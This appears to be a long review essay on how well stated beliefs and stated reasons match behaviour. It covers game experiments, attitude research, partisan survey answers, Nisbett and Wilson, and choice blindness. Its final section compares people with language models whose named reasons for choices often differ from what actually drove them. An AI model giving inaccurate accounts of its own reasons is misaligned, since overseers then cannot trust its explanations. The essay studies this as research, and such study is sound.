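In Nyarko and Schotter's experiment, 28 students played the same game 60 times against a fixed opponent. Before every move, they wrote down how likely they thought the opponent was to choose Green or Red. For one of the two players, choosing Green earned 6 points against Green and 3 against Red, while choosing Red earned 3 against Green and 5 against Red. Her best choice was therefore Green whenever she thought the opponent was more than 40% likely to choose Green. Players made the best response to their stated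 beliefs about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Only about 55% of choices were best responses to beliefs calculated from the opponent's past moves.

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), subjects played 14 games once each, with three possible moves per player. Almost half the time, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs about what their opponent would do. In *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), subjects played ten three-move games once each and chose the best response 67% of the time.

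Two later experiments tried to explain the failures. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2021) kept players' stated beliefs on the screen while the players chose. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli (2024) had 55 people choose among four boxes, trying to avoid the one that a randomly selected earlier participant had picked.

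The raw rates are hard to compare because a random choice is right more often when there are fewer options. The last column of the table adjusts for this on the assumption that a player follows her stated belief some of the time and otherwise picks at random. With k options, she makes the best response at a rate of s + (1 − s)/k, where s is the share of choices in which she follows her belief.

| Experiment | Options | Best responses | Random choice | Share following the belief (s) |
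|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Alempaki and colleagues | 3 | 54% | 33% | 31% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |

The adjustment is crude because it assumes that people who don't act on their beliefs choose at random, which they don't. But it removes the two-option game's apparent advantage over Rey-Biel's, and a real difference remains between his result and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's.

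### Why the rates differ

The working paper *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* suggests several reasons for that difference. The two players' payoffs in its games always added up to £12, so neither player could give up money to increase the pair's total. The payoffs were also small amounts stated in pounds instead of points, and players estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each move instead of giving a probability for one opponent. The fixed total probably matters least, because Schotter and Trevino report that Rey-Biel's rate was 69% in games with a fixed total and 65% in the others.

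Alempaki and colleagues tested concern for the other player more directly by having people rank every pair of payoffs before choosing. Judging the choices by these rankings instead of by money raised the best-response rate only from 54% to 57%. Forgetting can't explain the remaining failures, because the beliefs were in view. Players were also less likely to choose badly when a bad choice would cost them more. The best-response rate doesn't show this because it counts every failure equally. In the game used by Nyarko and Schotter, a player who chooses Red has a belief-action gap of 0.25 points if they put the chance of Green at 45%, and 2.5 points if they put it at 90%.

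Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker treated people's moves in a game and their stated beliefs about their opponent as noisy measures of one underlying belief, much as Smolin and Wilder later did with models' answers. In most of the games, they could reject the hypothesis that both came from the same belief. The stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the moves, so Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker think people see the game differently when they predict than when they move. People have to imagine an opponent's reasoning to predict what the opponent will do, but they can choose their own move without doing so.

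Wolff and Folli think the main problem is that many beliefs are uncertain. Their example is a bet on a football match. During an excited conversation, you think your team has a 60% chance of winning. On the way home you remember an injured player and put the chance at 33%, although you have learned nothing new. They propose that people have a spread of possible probabilities and draw a new one each time they consult their belief.

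Suppose someone's draws are spread evenly between 40% and 80%, and she should act when her belief is above 50%. A quarter of her draws fall below the threshold. If she draws once to choose and again to report, the two draws fall on opposite sides of the threshold 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the time. An experimenter would see her act on her stated belief in 62.5% of cases, even though she always reported sincerely and acted on the belief she had when she chose.

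Wolff and Folli devised this explanation after a puzzling result in their first experiment, where showing people more of the earlier choices did not make them more consistent. They then tested it on new data. When they asked for the same probabilities again after seven seconds, people often gave different ones, and less certain people made less consistent choices. Similarly, some language models reach different views when run twice on the same prompt, and players in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment stated beliefs that swung widely from round to round.

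Those swings could also arise if players chose a move on some other basis and then stated a belief that justified it. Nyarko and Schotter acknowledge this possibility, which is more plausible because they found that the stated beliefs predicted opponents' moves slightly less well than a simple average of past moves did. They reply that the players were not secretly following that average, but the players may have used some other method they didn't report.

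Asking people to state a belief may also change the behaviour that the belief is supposed to explain. Schotter and Trevino describe three studies of games in which people contribute to a shared fund. Asking lowered contributions in one, raised them in another and made no difference in the third. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found that asking changed play only for the player whose possible winnings were very unequal. Schotter and Trevino suspect that asking mainly makes people think earlier about what an opponent will do.

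Stated beliefs have matched people's choices more closely outside such games. In a study that Schotter and Trevino describe, Americans forecast inflation and later chose between a fixed sum and an investment whose return depended on inflation. Their choices largely matched their forecasts, and people who changed their forecasts between surveys tended to change their choices accordingly. An inflation forecast is simpler to apply than a prediction about another player who is also trying to predict your choice.

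### General attitudes and single acts

Psychologists reached a gloomier view by studying attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable evaluations rather than probabilities. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was strong, Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple. As he reported in *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934), they visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later he wrote to ask each of them whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90% said no.

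The replies contradict the welcome less than they appear to. The person who answered the letter may not have greeted the travellers. The letter also asked about a whole group, while the staff had met two well-dressed people with a white professor.

Allan Wicker's review *Attitudes Versus Actions* (1969) covered more than 40 studies and found that attitudes were only weakly related to behaviour, with correlations rarely above 0.3 and often close to zero. Later reviews found stronger relationships. Stephen Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) combined 88 studies that measured attitudes before behaviour, and found an average correlation of 0.38. If half of a group favours something and half does it, a correlation of 0.38 means that 69% of those in favour do it, compared with 31% of the rest. In *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (2006), Laura Glasman and Dolores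 Albarracín found that attitudes predicted behaviour best when they were easy to recall and stable over time. Direct experience made attitudes easier to recall, and people who were more confident in their attitudes had more stable ones. An attitude that people form only when a researcher asks about it is less likely to last until they have to act.

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977) that researchers had been wrong to expect a general attitude to predict a single act, because each act also depends on its target, setting and timing. They thought researchers should instead ask about the specific act they wanted to predict. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard provided an example in 1979, when they followed women's use of birth control pills over two years. Use correlated at 0.08 with the women's attitude to birth control, 0.32 with their attitude to the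 pills, 0.53 with their attitude to using the pills, and 0.57 with their attitude to using them during those two years.

A general attitude can still predict a general pattern. In an earlier study, Fishbein and Ajzen compared attitudes to religion with 100 religious behaviours. The average correlation with a single behaviour was about 0.14, but the correlation with the total was above 0.6. If each of n acts has a correlation r with the attitude and the acts have an average correlation c with one another, the total has a correlation of

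r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c).

If an attitude has a correlation of 0.14 with each single act, and the acts have an average correlation of 0.035 with each other, the attitude's correlation with the total of 100 acts is 0.66. The total is easier to predict because the other influences on each act largely cancel out, while the small influence of the attitude adds up. LaPiere compared a general policy with one visit, which is the sort of comparison most likely to make people look inconsistent.

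### Saying what one's party would like to hear

Insincerity is a more serious concern in politics. Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may hold different beliefs, or they may just be giving the answer that favours their side. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues offered some people a small reward for each correct answer, which shrank the gap between the parties by more than half. Also paying a smaller amount for "don't know" shrank it by about 80%. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015) that payment cut partisan bias on economic questions by roughly half.

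In a simplified version of the model used by Bullock and colleagues, paying for correct answers makes partisans answer honestly only if they are confident enough in what they believe. Suppose a Republican thinks it 60% likely that unemployment fell under a Democratic president, but gets as much enjoyment from saying it rose as from receiving 10 cents. With no payment, she says it rose. If a correct answer earns a dollar, the honest answer is worth 60 cents to her on average and the partisan one is worth 40 + 10 = 50 cents, so she answers honestly. If she thought it only 52% likely that unemployment fell, the honest answer would be worth 52 cents and the partisan one 48 + 10 = 58 cents, so she would still say it rose. The gap between the parties' answers that remains after payment may therefore still include some cheerleading, where people give the answer that favours their party over the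 one they believe.

Payment can also remove too much of the gap, because someone who distrusts official statistics may give the answer she expects the researchers to mark as correct while believing something else. The large effect of paying for "don't know" suggests another interpretation, that many people had no firm belief to express or conceal and answered out of party loyalty.

Research since 2020 has found more sincere disagreement. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let people look up information before answering. Paying people for correct answers reduced the partisan gap only modestly and did not change which sources they chose, although anyone who was only cheering for their party would have had a strong reason to consult the most reliable source. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair used several methods to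 detect insincere claims that the 2020 presidential election was fraudulent, and found that most people who made the claim seemed to believe it. The amount of cheerleading evidently depends on the question, so a correction estimated from answers about unemployment may not apply to answers about election fraud.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

People are worse at reporting what they used to believe. George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973), in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, asked high-school students for their views on busing children between districts to integrate schools. Some days later the students discussed busing in small groups. Each group included a well-prepared student who was secretly working with the experimenters and argued against the group's view. Many students changed their minds. When the experimenters asked them to recall their original answers, and said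 that they would check, the students remembered their original views as close to their new ones. Students who had not been in such a discussion remembered theirs fairly accurately.

Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams found a similar bias in *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), in people who had read a one-sided text about whether spanking is effective discipline. One explanation is that people lack a stored record of their old opinion, so they start from their current one and assume it has changed little. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they did not make, suggest a related weakness. A researcher who wants to know what someone believed when she acted should ask at the time, because a later answer may be sincere but describe a different belief.

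### Looking at the world to know one's own mind

Reports of present belief usually seem easier to make and less prone to error. The philosopher Gareth Evans offered an explanation in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone asked whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about armies, alliances and leaders, just as she would if asked whether there will be a war, and reports her conclusion as her belief, without inspecting her mind. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because one looks through the question about oneself to the question about the world. Alex Byrne points out that this method is very safe, because anyone who reasons "there will be a war, so I believe there will be a war" must already believe the premise, which makes the conclusion true.

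But a person using this method reports the judgement she makes now. Nishi Shah and David Velleman (2005) object in *Doxastic Deliberation* that thinking about the question may create a belief instead of revealing one she already had. That would explain how someone can sincerely give two different answers seven seconds apart. If her evidence points both ways, she may weigh it differently each time.

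The method also reveals little about habits. In the paper that discusses people who profess racial equality and act otherwise, Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who learns that a bridge on his route to work is closed and then drives towards it anyway. Ben would tell anyone who asked that the bridge was closed, so he isn't lying and his belief isn't vague. A single reminder would make him turn round, so he has not lost the information. Schwitzgebel thinks that Ben, like the people in the racial equality example, is between believing and not believing, because he would say the right thing but doesn't drive accordingly. To say that Ben believes the bridge is closed and fails to act on it would, in Schwitzgebel's view, give too much weight to what Ben would say.

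Tamar Gendler, in *Alief and Belief* (2008), would say that Ben still believes what he says. She separates beliefs from more automatic responses, which she calls aliefs. A visitor to the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believes that it is safe, but part of her responds as if she were about to fall. Gendler's account makes sincere statements a better guide to belief, but makes belief a worse guide to behaviour. Schwitzgebel's account does the reverse. No experiment described here could decide between the two accounts, because Gendler and Schwitzgebel agree about what Ben says and where he drives. Knowing which way Ben usually goes is more useful for predicting his route on an ordinary morning than settling what he believes.

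## How well people report why they acted

If someone stopped Ben on his way to the closed bridge and asked why he had gone that way, he would probably say that he always takes that road to work. He would be right, but a stranger who knew his routine could have given the same answer. So giving the right reason doesn't prove that he found it by looking inward. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) uses this point to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices, and that they explain their own behaviour much as they would explain anybody else's.

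### Influences people missed and influences they imagined

In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by took part in what seemed to be a consumer survey. They looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the share of people who chose each pair.

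| Far left | Second | Third | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |

Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

With 52 people, those percentages are 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices. By chance alone, about 13 people would have chosen each pair, so position may have swayed only about 8 of the 21 who chose the pair on the far right. The rest could have truthfully denied its influence. It is also unclear what the correct explanation would have been. Nisbett and Wilson guess that people looked from left to right and, out of a habit of shopping around, waited until the end to choose. The hand they used may also matter. In an earlier experiment that Nakajima and colleagues describe, people who picked items off shelves with their right hand took 62% of them from the far right, and people who used their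 left hand took 63% from the far left. Other researchers who tried to repeat the stocking study got mixed results.

In another of the paper's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, learning the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, though, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them.

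People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some versions made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the story. But 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

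An experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931 is perhaps the most convincing. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of them a hint he knew to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of those people credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

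### The argument from outside observers

These errors show that people's explanations can be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson base their account of where the explanations come from on an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would be meeting the reader later. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities, then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file answered general questions instead, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

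The table shows how closely the readers' average reports matched the observers' predictions and the facts' real effects on the ratings.

| Rating | Match with observers | Match with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The observers were about as accurate as the readers on every rating. From this and similar comparisons, Nisbett and Wilson reason as follows:

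1. People are often wrong about what influenced them, even when they remember both the influence and their response to it.
2. Observers with only a description of the situation name the same influences, including the wrong ones.
3. Observers can't see into anyone's mind, so they must be relying on shared theories about what usually causes what.
4. The people themselves are therefore probably relying on those theories too. Their reports are accurate when the theory happens to fit the case.

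Nisbett and Wilson argue that if people's explanations of their own behaviour don't differ from observers' explanations, nobody needs to assume that people draw on what the psychologist Daryl Bem called "a fount of privileged knowledge". They accept that people know private facts. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests can check that her worst enemies weren't there, which an observer can't do. But she still has to infer that the guests were the reason she enjoyed it.

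By this argument, a report is evidence of inner access only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's. Researchers have since applied this test to language models.

The data are weaker than the argument. When both groups are right, as they were about intelligence, their agreement is uninformative, because a person with perfect inner access would also agree with a well-informed observer. Cases in which both groups were wrong are more useful, but each of those correlations rests on only five facts, and with so few points a correlation of 0.11 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.86 to 0.90. Averaging also hides the differences between people that would reveal inner access. If the spilled coffee charmed one reader and annoyed another, and both reported this accurately, their reports would average out to "no effect", the same as those of two observers who thought the coffee was irrelevant.

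### What the critics left standing

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They also thought the claim was too hard to refute, since Nisbett and Wilson could attribute wrong reports to people's mistaken theories about what causes behaviour, and correct reports to theories that happened to be right. They further objected that most of the experiments compared groups, so each participant saw only one version of the situation and couldn't know what would have happened in the other. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons.

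K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), objected to the questions asked in such studies. They argued that people can accurately report whatever they are attending to at the time. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in her head can say "720" and "144" as she reaches them. If an experimenter waits until later, she may have forgotten. If the experimenter asks why she did something, she has to infer a cause, perhaps from a general theory, because she never attended to that information. On this view, participants in the stocking study could not have answered the question from memory.

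Ben Newell and David Shanks went further in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), arguing that any test of awareness should be given promptly and should cover the information people actually used. Suppose people examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. They would usually choose a pair on the right, but they would be choosing by quality, which is the reason they gave. Position would affect only the order in which they looked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that readers who take the stocking case as evidence against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

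That defence works for the stockings, although anyone who says one of two identical pairs is better made is still wrong about the stockings. It works less well for Maier's cords, where people had seen the useful hint a minute earlier but credited a different one.

Nisbett and Wilson are right that people miss real influences on their behaviour, especially those that show up only in a comparison between groups, and readily supply plausible reasons instead. They are also right that an accurate report isn't enough to establish inner access. But their experiments don't establish their broader claim, that even correct reports never come from such access. They acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that people might do better if interrupted during the process or coached in introspection.

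### Explaining a choice one never made

It is hard to show that a healthy person is confabulating, because nobody knows her true reason, but with some neurological patients it is obvious. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain. The researchers showed a snow scene to the half that doesn't control speech and a chicken's claw to the half that does. His left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel, to go with the snow. When asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

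*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to create a similar case in healthy people. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On a few trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants pointed out the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials. Even counting those mentioned in interviews afterwards, participants reported no more than 26% of the switches. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

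Participants who missed the switch usually gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made. One said he liked earrings, which can't have been his reason for choosing, because only the woman he had rejected wore them. Other explanations, such as "nice eyes", might also have been true of the original choice.

In a follow-up, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues collected 391 explanations from 80 people and compared those for real choices with those for switched ones. They counted types of words and used software to measure similarity of meaning, and found very few differences. One interpretation is that people also make up their explanations of real choices. But in both cases a person is looking at a face and saying what is attractive about it, so the wording might be similar even if only one explanation came from memory.

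Choice blindness also occurs with opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. After they had filled it in, a hidden patch of glue lifted off two of the statements and exposed others with the opposite meaning, so that their ratings now supported the reverse view. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many then argued clearly for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes earlier.

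False answers attributed to people can change their later opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reversed some of the answers that people had given on political issues. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions had still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also been asked to argue for them. It is unclear how far such changes extend. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, an Argentine study of political statements, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no effect on how people intended to vote. They also found that people were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they didn't notice the alteration.

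### Noticing the switch and keeping quiet

That drop in confidence suggests that some people register more than they say. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and switched the result eight times for each person. Participants objected to 56% of the switches. Afterwards, the experimenters explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet of all 30. The participants identified 83% of the switches they hadn't mentioned.

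Ten people did not mention the wrong pictures during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight admitted giving reasons for the picture on the screen. Confabulation requires sincerity, so a person who knowingly plays along isn't confabulating.

The result was much less clear with faces. A second group of 23 people later identified only 29% of the switches they hadn't mentioned. They may have inferred some of these, since people who know about the trick can look at a pair, see which picture they prefer and remember explaining why they chose the other. Grassi and colleagues also found that people's pupils widened after a switch, as they do in response to surprise, whether or not people mentioned it. But with faces this happened even for switches that people neither mentioned nor identified later, so wider pupils may not always mean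 that someone consciously noticed the switch.

These findings probably mean that the original effect is real but smaller than first reported. The computer version gave people five seconds to look before they spoke, and people suspect a computer error more easily than sleight of hand. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the 2005 experiment had confirmed that people weren't simply afraid to speak up.

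People can also do better with help. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the card trick, but for some choices a trained interviewer guided the participant through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches, compared with about 20% in the earlier work. The interview evidently made them more aware of what they had chosen. The experiment had no independent measure of their reasons, so it doesn't show whether the reasons they gave were correct.

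### Comparing stated reasons with a hundred choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues did have such a measure. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), they asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people rated how much weight they had given each attribute.

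The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices. In the simplest model, the value of a home is the sum of its attribute scores, each multiplied by a weight:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉.

Suppose home A scores two points higher than home B for size, three points lower for quiet, and the same on everything else. Someone who chooses A shows that 2 × w(size) is greater than 3 × w(quiet), so size matters to them more than 1.5 times as much as quiet. A hundred such choices narrow down all nine weights, with some allowance for slips. This model, in which people weigh every attribute, fitted only about 40% of them. The others used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models of those shortcuts. They argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone weighed every attribute.

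The correlation between each person's nine stated weights and the nine fitted ones averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It averaged 0.57 in a study of films, in which people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, so accuracy only required naming it. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

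Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights accurately.

| Average correlation with fitted weights | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| The person who chose | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| An observer of the same choices | 0.63 | 0.32 |

This is the best evidence that people know something about their reasons that an outsider can't work out. The result surprised specialists too. Of 147 decision scientists who read a description of the homes study, only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80, and the average prediction was 0.44.

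Nisbett and Wilson could accept that the reports were accurate, because they predicted accuracy when the real causes are obvious and plausible, as the size of a home is. It is harder for them to explain why participants were more accurate than observers. One possibility is that people already knew their own tastes. A woman who has always hated traffic can say so without any insight into how she made these 100 choices. Morris and colleagues found that observers were no more accurate about people of similar age, race and background, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, because people with similar demographics can have very different tastes. They had also told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, which people rarely do in daily life. Every possible influence was on the list of attributes, so the study couldn't reveal one that nobody suspected, such as position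 in a row.

Self-knowledge seems weaker in some other settings. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* asked parents to choose between schools and say what had mattered to them. In about 16% of choices, parents' stated weights would have led to a different school from the weights fitted to their decisions. The correlation between importance ratings and fitted weights averaged only 0.39. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.80, because it measures differences between parents on each attribute. A parent can know that distance matters more to her than class size without knowing whether it matters more to her than to other parents.

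People can even predict reactions that psychologists had considered unconscious. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly someone sorts words and faces when, for example, pleasant words share a key with white faces rather than black ones. Scores match people's stated attitudes poorly, which many researchers took as a sign that people are unaware of what the test measures. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their own scores for five social groups. Within a typical person, predictions and scores correlated above 0.5, and one of the four studies indicated that people were doing more than guessing how people in general would respond. A person may therefore reject an attitude when asked for her considered opinion and still know that she has the reaction. Predicting a reaction is easier than explaining an action, though, because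 a person can look at the faces and notice how she feels.

### Inferring one's own mind

A good theory has to explain both Maier's cord result and people's advantage over observers. Bem proposed that people often learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by observing their behaviour and its circumstances. A man asked whether he likes brown bread might reply that he must, because he is always eating it. Bem called this self-perception and limited it to cases where internal cues are weak or ambiguous.

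Self-perception is a good explanation for the lasting effects of choice blindness. If someone believes she rated a policy highly, she has a reason to conclude that she supports it. *Depolarizing American voters* offers this explanation for a study in which voters who received false feedback about their survey answers came to see themselves as more open to both candidates. But people in the homes study must have had evidence besides their behaviour, because the observers saw the same choices and did worse.

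In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argues that people understand themselves with the same mental faculty they use to understand others, and that this faculty never has direct access to a judgement or decision. It has more evidence in one's own case, including feelings, mental images and inner speech. Suppose a woman choosing a home says silently to herself, "too much traffic". On Carruthers's account, those words are only evidence of her decision, but she interprets them so quickly that she seems to observe the decision itself. When such evidence is missing or misleading, she produces a plausible reason in the same way and doesn't notice the difference.

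This explains both the successes and the failures, but it is hard to test against the older view that people sometimes observe their decisions directly, because almost any advantage a person has over observers could come from inner speech or some other private clue. Which view is right matters less for judging how far to trust a report than whether the person had relevant thoughts at the time and still remembers them.

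### Why a made-up reason feels certain

People are usually confident about the reasons they give for their actions. Emily Pronin attributes this confidence to the introspection illusion, her term for the tendency to treat one's own introspections as far better evidence than they are. Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) found that people consider themselves less biased than the average American. In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), Pronin and Matthew Kugler traced this partly to the fact that people judge whether others are biased by their behaviour, but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for a biased motive. Most biases leave no trace in those thoughts, so people conclude that they were fair. Participants who first read about how much of judgement happens outside awareness did not claim to be less biased than others.

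The shoppers' denials fit this account. A shopper who tries to recall whether position influenced her remembers no thought about it, and takes that as evidence that it didn't. A false reason can also feel the same as a true one, because both come to mind easily and make sense of her choice.

People who feel they understand themselves well are also not reliably more accurate about why they acted. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. They completed tests of attention and reasoning, and questionnaires about how much they reflect on themselves and how well they understand their own thoughts. None of these measures reliably predicted who would be right about their own choices.

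## What models say about their own reasons, compared with people

Morris and colleagues could check people's accounts of their reasons against the hundred choices each person had made, and a language model can make thousands. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options and name the attribute that mattered most. They then compared the named attribute with the one that best explained the choice.

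### The attribute a model names

In one version, the model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug was better than the other in at least one respect. The model had to pick the one that would do more for patients over five years and answer in a single line such as "A. Safety." Two other versions used public policies and software. Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and with less reasoning.

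For each model and subject, they fitted a statistical model to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. Every problem came in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and which option was called A, and the language model answered each version three times. If d is the number of steps by which A beats B on an attribute, the fitted model is

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

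Each product βd is one attribute's contribution to the choice. Freedman and Toni use "driver" for the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted option.

Suppose the fitted weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.7 for safety, 0.4 for adherence and 0.3 for durability, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one step better than drug B on efficacy and adherence, two steps worse on safety and one step worse on durability. The contributions are +1.0, +0.4, −1.4 and −0.3, which sum to −0.3. The fitted model therefore gives A a 43% chance of being chosen and predicts B, mainly because A is worse on safety.

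The fitted models predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighs all four attributes equally. The language models named the driver in 61.0% of cases, ranging from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy. Extra reasoning raised this rate for every language model except Ministral, whose choices also became harder to predict. The language models weren't naming attributes at random, because when Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the label, the models named it in at most 0.3% of answers.

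### How much of the gap is error in the fitted model

About half of the 39-point gap may come from the way Freedman and Toni define the driver. In the example, the language model should choose drug A 43% of the time. If it chooses A and gives "Efficacy" as its reason, the answer counts as a mismatch, because the driver is the main reason for choosing B. The fitted models predicted the wrong option in about 20% of cases, and in all of those a language model that gave a reason favouring its own choice would be marked wrong. If the language models always did this, all their matches came from the other 80.4% of cases, where their match rate was 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

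The language models were also inconsistent, naming the same attribute in two answers to the same problem only 62% of the time. No single attribute per problem could therefore have matched more than about 79% of their answers. Close cases added further disagreement between the named attribute and the driver. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option actually chosen, the two differed in 42% of the closest quarter of cases, where the top two contributions were nearly equal, and in 11% of the quarter with the clearest driver.

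More flexible fitted models gave almost the same results, but they all treated a step from low to medium like a step from medium to high, so none could represent a language model that rejects any drug with low safety.

Error in the fitted model doesn't explain all the mismatches. In three settings, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the driver, and removed one or the other from the description. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36%. The models were inconsistent, so some choices would have changed anyway, but that applies to both figures. When the stated reason and the fitted model disagreed, the fitted model was usually the better guide to what mattered.

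The 61% figure therefore understates how well the models did, but even 76% would be less impressive than it sounds, because each option had only one to three attributes in its favour. If the ratings were evenly spread, a model that picked one of those attributes at random would match the driver in roughly 60% to 70% of the correctly predicted cases.

Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. The top-scoring attribute matched the driver in 61.3% of cases, so having just made the choice gave the model no clear advantage. This is not evidence of inner access under the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people. However, the model in the fresh conversation is an unusually well-informed observer, because it has the same preferences as the model that made the choice.

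### Planted hints in the chain of thought

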